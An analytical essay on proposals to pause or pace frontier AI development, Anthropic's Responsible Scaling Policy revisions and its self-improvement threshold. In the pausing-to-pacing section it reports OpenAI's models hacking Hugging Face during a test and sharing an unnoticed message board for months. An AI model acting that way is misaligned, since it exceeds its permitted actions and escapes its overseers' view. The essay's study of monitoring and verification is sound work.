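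Favaro and Clark think verification may still be possible. They cite the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a class of missiles and let each other's inspectors check. They concede that building the infrastructure and trust for such regimes took decades, and write that "we don't have that long". The treaty also had only two main parties and covered missiles, which inspectors could count.

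The advanced chip is probably AI's closest equivalent to a missile. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Goldstein (2026) argues that a pause would be unenforceable without control of the chip supply chain, including physical verification devices. A few companies design most AI chips and TSMC of Taiwan makes most of them, so inspectors would have an obvious place to start. But Goldstein notes that total AI computing capacity has grown by more than 300% a year since 2022, so many chips are already in use. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a hidden run needs. If efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, a run that needs 90,000 chips today would need 30,000 next year and 10,000 the year after.

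Goldstein thinks Anthropic is right to raise the alarm but understates both the dangers and the barriers to control. He points out that the word "China" never appears in the essay, although a global pause can't happen without Beijing. Favaro and Clark's "multiple countries" presumably includes China, but they don't explain why its government would agree.

### Warning while racing

David Sacks, Donald Trump's former AI adviser, attacked Anthropic for warning about recursive self-improvement and then racing ahead anyway. Outlook Business quotes him summarizing the company's position as "you want the government to save us from... you".

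Favaro and Clark answer that stopping alone would achieve little. A single laboratory could pause immediately, but this would only change which laboratory leads and wouldn't start the wider deliberation they think is missing. In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), RogerDearnaley put hypothetical numbers on similar reasoning. If AI has an 80% chance of going well when you build it quickly and a 60% chance when anyone else does, stopping alone makes the outcome worse. That follows from the numbers, but any laboratory that trusts itself more than its rivals can use the same argument, and if they all do, none of them stops. So the argument supports Anthropic's refusal to pause alone only if Anthropic is safer than the others, which an outsider has no reason to take on trust.

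According to Outlook Business, Gary Marcus called the statement "cost-free" rhetoric ahead of Anthropic's expected share sale, about an option that the company doesn't plan to take. Nolan reports that Anthropic had filed confidential paperwork for the sale the week before. Marcus was right that the statement required nothing of Anthropic in June, because neither condition held. It is harder to judge whether the company would act if both did. Futurism observed that an industry-wide halt would cement Anthropic's dominance. This is a reason to suspect the company's motives, but it also makes its prediction of a pause more believable, since the leader has the least to lose from a freeze.

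Others doubted that a pause could ever happen. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa gave it "zero chance" and said that, even leaving China aside, Elon Musk would never slow down. Anthropic didn't answer the magazine's questions about how a pause would work. Techzine's *Anthropic's AI fearmongering isn't what it appears to be* calls the idea untenable because nobody can keep every laboratory from developing new models, and compares it to the failed 2023 open letter that asked for a pause on systems beyond GPT-4. The comparison isn't quite fair, since Anthropic set conditions because some laboratories might not stop. But if Techzine is right that nobody can stop them all, the conditions will never be met and Anthropic will never have to pause.

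Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, was more hopeful. Outlook Business reports that he thought the proposal less far-fetched than it would have seemed until recently, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all moved towards more robust review of models.

### From pausing to pacing

Over the summer the debate moved from pausing AI development to "pacing" it. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by thezvi, describes a July letter that called for preparations to potentially pace the frontier. Like the June essay, the letter was about having the option. The debate grew more urgent when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. According to thezvi, OpenAI had been training models for months while they shared what amounted to a message board, and discovered this only after the attack. This is discouraging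 for verification, because if a laboratory can miss what its own models are doing for months, an outside inspector may well miss more.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited the attack in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that he wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, without halting training or technical progress. He believed even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

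His plan had three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to what employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where coordination is legally difficult. Finally, the United States would try to coordinate with China while keeping its export controls on chips.

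The evaluators are the part closest to the verification systems in the June essay, and Anthropic committed to them without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same, and Musk replied "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Giansiracusa had used Musk as his example of a man who would never slow down. Musk's reply endorsed the idea but didn't commit him to anything. The access has since fallen short of the promise. The laboratories are letting evaluators in but not giving them full employee-like access, partly to protect intellectual property, according to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Evaluators inside willing companies also can't find a secret training run somewhere else.

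On 30 November Amodei went further, but also seemed to step back from the June statement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he still thinks "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely.

This doesn't strictly contradict Favaro and Clark, because one can want the ability to pause without wanting to use it. But they wrote that a pause isn't necessarily impossible in principle, while Amodei calls it infeasible. His worry about authoritarian states wouldn't apply under the June conditions, since those states' labs would have verifiably stopped too. His other two reasons would remain. thezvi therefore wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if all relevant parties joined it.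 Without an answer, nobody can tell whether Amodei still expects what Anthropic said it expected in June.

Amodei adds in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", apparently meaning if Anthropic stopped believing it could build AI safely. In one respect this is stronger than the June statement, because it does not depend on what rivals do. But Anthropic alone decides what it believes, and thezvi sees no explanation of how the company would notice that it was wrong.

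### The six-week delay

In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that no safety incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models.

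The delay is a small version of the unilateral step that Favaro and Clark said would accomplish much less than the pause they described. Nobody had built the verification systems, and Anthropic didn't wait for rivals to join. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of it.

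The effect on the pace of progress is smaller. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks and then continued at the doubled pace METR estimated, a year would bring 92 weeks' worth of progress at the old pace. Progress hasn't stopped, because smaller-scale research continues, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.

Some readers doubted that the delay was real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one generation of models and was now using its computers for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a fake pause after such a public statement would provoke a whistleblower. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes a critic who thought that Anthropic had missed its schedule and rebranded the delay as restraint. The same article says that Anthropic's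 share prospectus had disclosed a postponement of more than a month in late October. If so, an outright invention is unlikely, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal liability, though a real postponement could still have required little sacrifice.

To settle this, Anthropic would have to show outsiders its original training schedule and how it is using its computers now. Its embedded evaluators could check both, and if they publicly confirmed them, that would also be a small test of verification.

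Investors don't seem to have seen the delay as a serious sacrifice. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the shares, which first traded on 19 November, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though one day's price can move for many reasons. Anthropic's reassignment of staff is better evidence of a real sacrifice. Dozens of technical employees have moved to alignment, security and related work, and more than 100 others are to follow.

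### A waiting period between models

Anthropic also adopted a rule aimed directly at recursive self-improvement. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model in research to make future models more capable. Safety work is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, a period that a qualified agency could extend.

The wait limits how fast a self-improving loop could run. If each model had to help build the next one, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, even if building them took no time. A 60-day wait would allow six, and a 90-day wait four. Frontier models now arrive months apart, so Anthropic's rule barely restricts the company's current work, and 26 generations a year would be far too many for people to study each one properly. The legal version would be a real limit, but the previous model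 could keep doing research during the wait, and much would depend on how the law defined a model capable enough to trigger it.

According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei presents Anthropic's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. He argues that self-regulation isn't enough and wants a law that would let regulators block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. His proposal covers, in general terms, the three things missing in June: what triggers a block (crossing a threshold), what lifts it (better safety) and who adjudicates (a qualified agency). But he doesn't propose values for the thresholds.

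It is also unclear how hard Anthropic will push for such a law. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, cited by Diario TI, says the company's lobbying aims at minimal oversight. A draft bill from Anthropic that came to light in October would have overridden state AI laws, but Amodei now wants states to be free to go further than a federal law.

### Pachocki's shared limits

OpenAI had made its own proposal eight days earlier. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to agree on limits they won't cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* reports that he would base the limits on perplexity "and other measurements", and that Altman backed him.

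Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in text it hasn't seen. OpenAI tracks its logarithm:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p

Here N is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower scores are better. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began solving long-standing mathematical problems. If the scores use natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76. Pachocki expects more new abilities at scores between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be.

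A limit on perplexity is easier to write into an agreement than a promise to slow down, but perplexity reflects only pretraining. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and was far more capable. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed all of that progress. Laboratories also use different training data and split text into tokens differently, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Testing every model on the same text and scoring it per character would correct for the difference in tokens, but not in training data.

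PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki set no first limit or date. As one milestone, he suggests a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He leaves open how to measure success and who would verify it, according to IBTimes' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

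Amodei welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure of capability, but Anthropic and OpenAI still disagree about who should enforce the limits. Hours after Amodei's November essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a plan for limiting superintelligence. Diario TI reports that the plan relies on standards agreed between companies and gives government no specific role. Unless the companies brought in an outside adjudicator, they would decide for themselves whether they were entitled to cross a limit, even though they stand to gain from crossing it.

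## How the essay relates to the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic has judged its models against its own Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) since first publishing it in September 2023. The RSP covers much of the essay's subject. It contains a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and terms on which Anthropic would delay its own work. Favaro and Clark never name the policy, although Anthropic had rewritten those terms only three months before the essay appeared.

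### How the pause became conditional

Anthropic built the original policy on if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of capability, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards in place, which it called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, still committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Under that commitment, Anthropic would have to stop if its safeguards fell behind its models, even if every rival carried on.

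Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, replaced that promise with two lists: what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The firm commitments that remain are mostly about procedure. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months and keep a public roadmap of safety goals, though the goals themselves are "not hard commitments". It must also let staff report breaches, and must hire an outside party about once a year to check that it followed its procedures. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only if their case rests heavily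 on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the danger anyway. The Trust's financially disinterested trustees generally elect the majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

Anthropic's main reason for the change is a collective action problem. The essay makes a similar case against pausing alone, which would let the least careful developers set the pace. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*.

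Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the new version. It often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold or only come near it, the US federal government had lost interest in safety rules, and some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. As an example of the last, it cited a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

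These reasons don't all support the same conclusion. Unclear thresholds make it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act, which is the harm Anthropic describes. But they don't make it hard for Anthropic to hold back its own models, and by its own account it applied the stricter safeguards whenever it was unsure. The impossibility of the higher safeguards is a better reason. A company that promises to stop until it has safeguards nobody can build has promised to stop indefinitely, which gives it a strong incentive to find that its model falls just short of the threshold.

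Tech Trenches is worried precisely because it accepts Anthropic's logic. In its account, nobody had to lie for the strongest promise in the industry to be dropped once it became a disadvantage. Anthropic had also dropped an earlier promise, made in 2023, to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out in May 2025 that the company was releasing Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections without having done so. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current one set capability thresholds for ASL-4.

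The policy's changelog records the change under March 2025, so Anthropic wasn't hiding it. But in both cases the company removed a promise shortly before it would have become difficult to keep. The policy allows amendments, so neither removal breached its terms. Anyone relying on an Anthropic commitment still has to allow for the chance that Anthropic will rewrite it when it becomes hard to keep.

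### The competitor conditions beside the essay's

In Appendix A of Version 3.0, Anthropic describes two situations in which it would still delay a "highly capable" model, meaning roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress. The table compares these situations with the pause in the essay.

| | RSP: Anthropic is ahead | RSP: rivals are demonstrably safe | Essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can show that catastrophic risk is contained | Verification systems exist, and other developers at or near the frontier verifiably slow or pause |
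| What rivals must do | Nothing | Make their models safe, but not slow down | Slow down or stop |
| What Anthropic does | Delays as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | Delays as needed until it matches its rivals' safety | Slows or pauses |
| What ends it | The argument succeeds, or Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead | Anthropic catches up | Not stated |
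| Who decides | Anthropic, on its "best judgment" | Anthropic, on its "best efforts" | Not stated |
| Strength of wording | "We will" | "We will" | "We expect that we would" |

The RSP goes further than the essay in one respect. If Anthropic were well ahead and couldn't show that its model was safe, the RSP would require it to wait even if nobody else did. The RSP's wording is also firmer, but both of its delays depend on what Anthropic believes about its competitors. Anthropic could end the delay for a leader by concluding that its lead had shrunk.

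The essay covers a situation that the RSP leaves open. Suppose several companies, including Anthropic, are within a few months of one another, and at least one of the others can't show that its models are safe. Neither of the RSP's delays applies, because Anthropic isn't clearly ahead and its rivals aren't all demonstrably safe. A third clause in the appendix says that Anthropic will try to match any clearly better safeguard that a competitor has adopted at similar cost, but won't necessarily delay while doing so. Of the two documents, only the essay provides for a pause in such a race, and it requires the rival that can't show safety to stop too.

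The essay's pause also has less standing inside Anthropic than the RSP does, because no comparable procedures protect it. To change the RSP, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have to propose an amendment, the board has to approve it after consulting the trust, and Anthropic has to publish the new text by the day it takes effect. Staff can also report suspected breaches of the RSP anonymously.

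The RSP permits the pause that Favaro and Clark describe. In April 2026 Anthropic added a clarification that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, even if the policy doesn't require it. But of the two documents, only the RSP has procedures that could hold Anthropic to its commitments, and they don't cover this pause.

### What has to double

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research to the RSP in October 2024. In version 3.0, it defined the threshold as a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers weren't sure whether this meant doubling the rate of AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity. In version 3.1, dated 2 April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in aggregate AI capabilities.

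The current definition is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. This was still the latest version in mid-November. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found that the most recent entry on Anthropic's policy page was its August Risk Report. Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It will also do so if there is "dramatic acceleration", for which three things have to be true:

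1. Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the baseline rate. They have to beat both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
2. It must be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and not just more staff, computing power or general productivity.
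3. If the trend continues, it must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

The third condition brings the threshold close to the compounding gains that Favaro and Clark predict. It would exclude a one-off jump to a faster but steady pace.

Doubling the rate of progress is harder than it sounds, because progress in AI multiplies. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, so the effective scale of training grows by

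3 × 3 = 9

Fitting two such years into one would mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If computing power still only triples, better algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27. The laboratory would then have to make three ordinary years of algorithmic progress in one (3 × 3 × 3 = 27).

Favaro and Clark's figures for code and uplift can't show whether that is happening, because they measure at most the inputs to research. Anthropic notes in the policy that doubling those inputs doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

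According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, the average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The essay gave a multiple of eight for the typical engineer one quarter earlier. The two figures may use different kinds of average, and a few engineers running many agents could raise the mean. But even a much smaller rise would have been far out of proportion to the models' progress, which METR put at about twice its earlier pace.

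The essay's time-horizon trend is closer to the RSP's criterion. If task length used to double every seven months and now doubles every four, its growth rate has risen by a factor of 7/4 = 1.75, just short of doubling. But time horizons measure only one kind of capability, and the trend doesn't show how much of the speed-up came from AI.

### The verdicts

Anthropic was finding the threshold hard to apply before it wrote version 3.0. On 10 February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the lower of the two AI research thresholds it then used. But it added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would have liked.

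By the time of the August Risk Report, the question was whether the pace had doubled. Zinner reports that METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed that threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. In September, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. That estimate doesn't rule out a doubling, but Anthropic did not conclude that it had reached the threshold.

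Anthropic changed its position in the prospectus for its share sale. In the first public version, on 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it admitted that this had happened before and wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, though it hadn't designated any current model as exceeding it. On 10 November it removed the statement about current models and wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this determination on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current models.

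Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2 the day before, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). In the model's system card, Anthropic wrote that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model didn't seem close to replacing the company's researchers.

The two statements are compatible because the system card concerns one model, while the prospectus concerns the pace of a whole series, including models that don't exist yet. The words "observe or expect" allow Anthropic to judge the series before any single model qualifies. Version 3.0 would have made this harder, because its test was whether "a model" could compress two years of progress into one.

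There is a good case for ruling early. A benchmark can only show faster progress after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waits for the benchmark will apply its safeguards late. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, thought a forecast was unnecessary because it seemed to her, from METR's report and the wording of the RSP, that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

However, outsiders can't check Anthropic's expectation. Zinner notes that Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Anthropic had also redacted forecasts for future models from METR's assessment. It also had legal and commercial reasons to declare the threshold met in a prospectus. Lawyers want a prospectus to disclose every risk, and faster research is what Anthropic is selling to investors. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* describes "closing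 the loop", or recursive self-improvement, as the company's core business plan. The declaration is therefore weaker evidence than a finding that Anthropic had reasons to avoid.

### What the determination requires

Under the earlier policy, a threshold crossed without adequate safeguards meant that Anthropic had to stop. Under version 3.4 it brings a list of projects. Anthropic says it will:

- pursue ambitious research into security against the world's best-resourced attackers
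- keep records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems
- assess Claude's alignment systematically, partly by examining the model's internal workings
- get better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programmes combined
- report on all of this, subject to review by at least one independent expert.

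Some of this was under way before the determination. Anthropic had announced in April that it had launched the security projects.

The industry list is much more demanding. A developer at this threshold should be able to argue convincingly that top-tier states can't cause catastrophic harm by stealing its model's weights, that no insider, including the chief executive, can misuse the model, and that the model has no dangerous goals. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet these standards, but the reporting rules in version 3.0 require it to discuss whether it has crossed a threshold and, where relevant, whether it is meeting the matching industry standards. The next Risk Report should therefore disclose any standards it isn't meeting.

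The lighter consequences may have made the declaration easier. If the determination had forced Anthropic to stop training nine days before its shares began trading, the company would have been under enormous pressure to find that the pace was still below the threshold. The best argument for the February rewrite is that a company is more likely to admit crossing a threshold when it loses little by doing so. The drawback is that crossing it no longer forces Anthropic to stop training.

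The competitor conditions don't seem to require a delay either. Anthropic would be bound as the leader only if it had clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. But Amodei says that American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and Freedom Bunker quotes Logan Kilpatrick of Google saying in September that his company saw "early signs of recursive self-improvement". Anthropic would be bound by its rivals' safety only if it had strong evidence that all of them had catastrophic risk under control, which is hard to believe of OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. The six-week pretraining delay and the 14-day wait therefore look like voluntary steps beyond the policy.

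Anthropic may still write a limit on self-improvement into the RSP. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, citing the 2 November filing, reports that the company doesn't currently expect to be able to let Claude design and build frontier models safely without meaningful human oversight. Anthropic was considering updating the policy to keep people in control of that work. Such a rule would apply to recursive self-improvement as the essay defines it, and Anthropic could adopt it with its board's approval, without waiting for Congress, a verification system or other developers.
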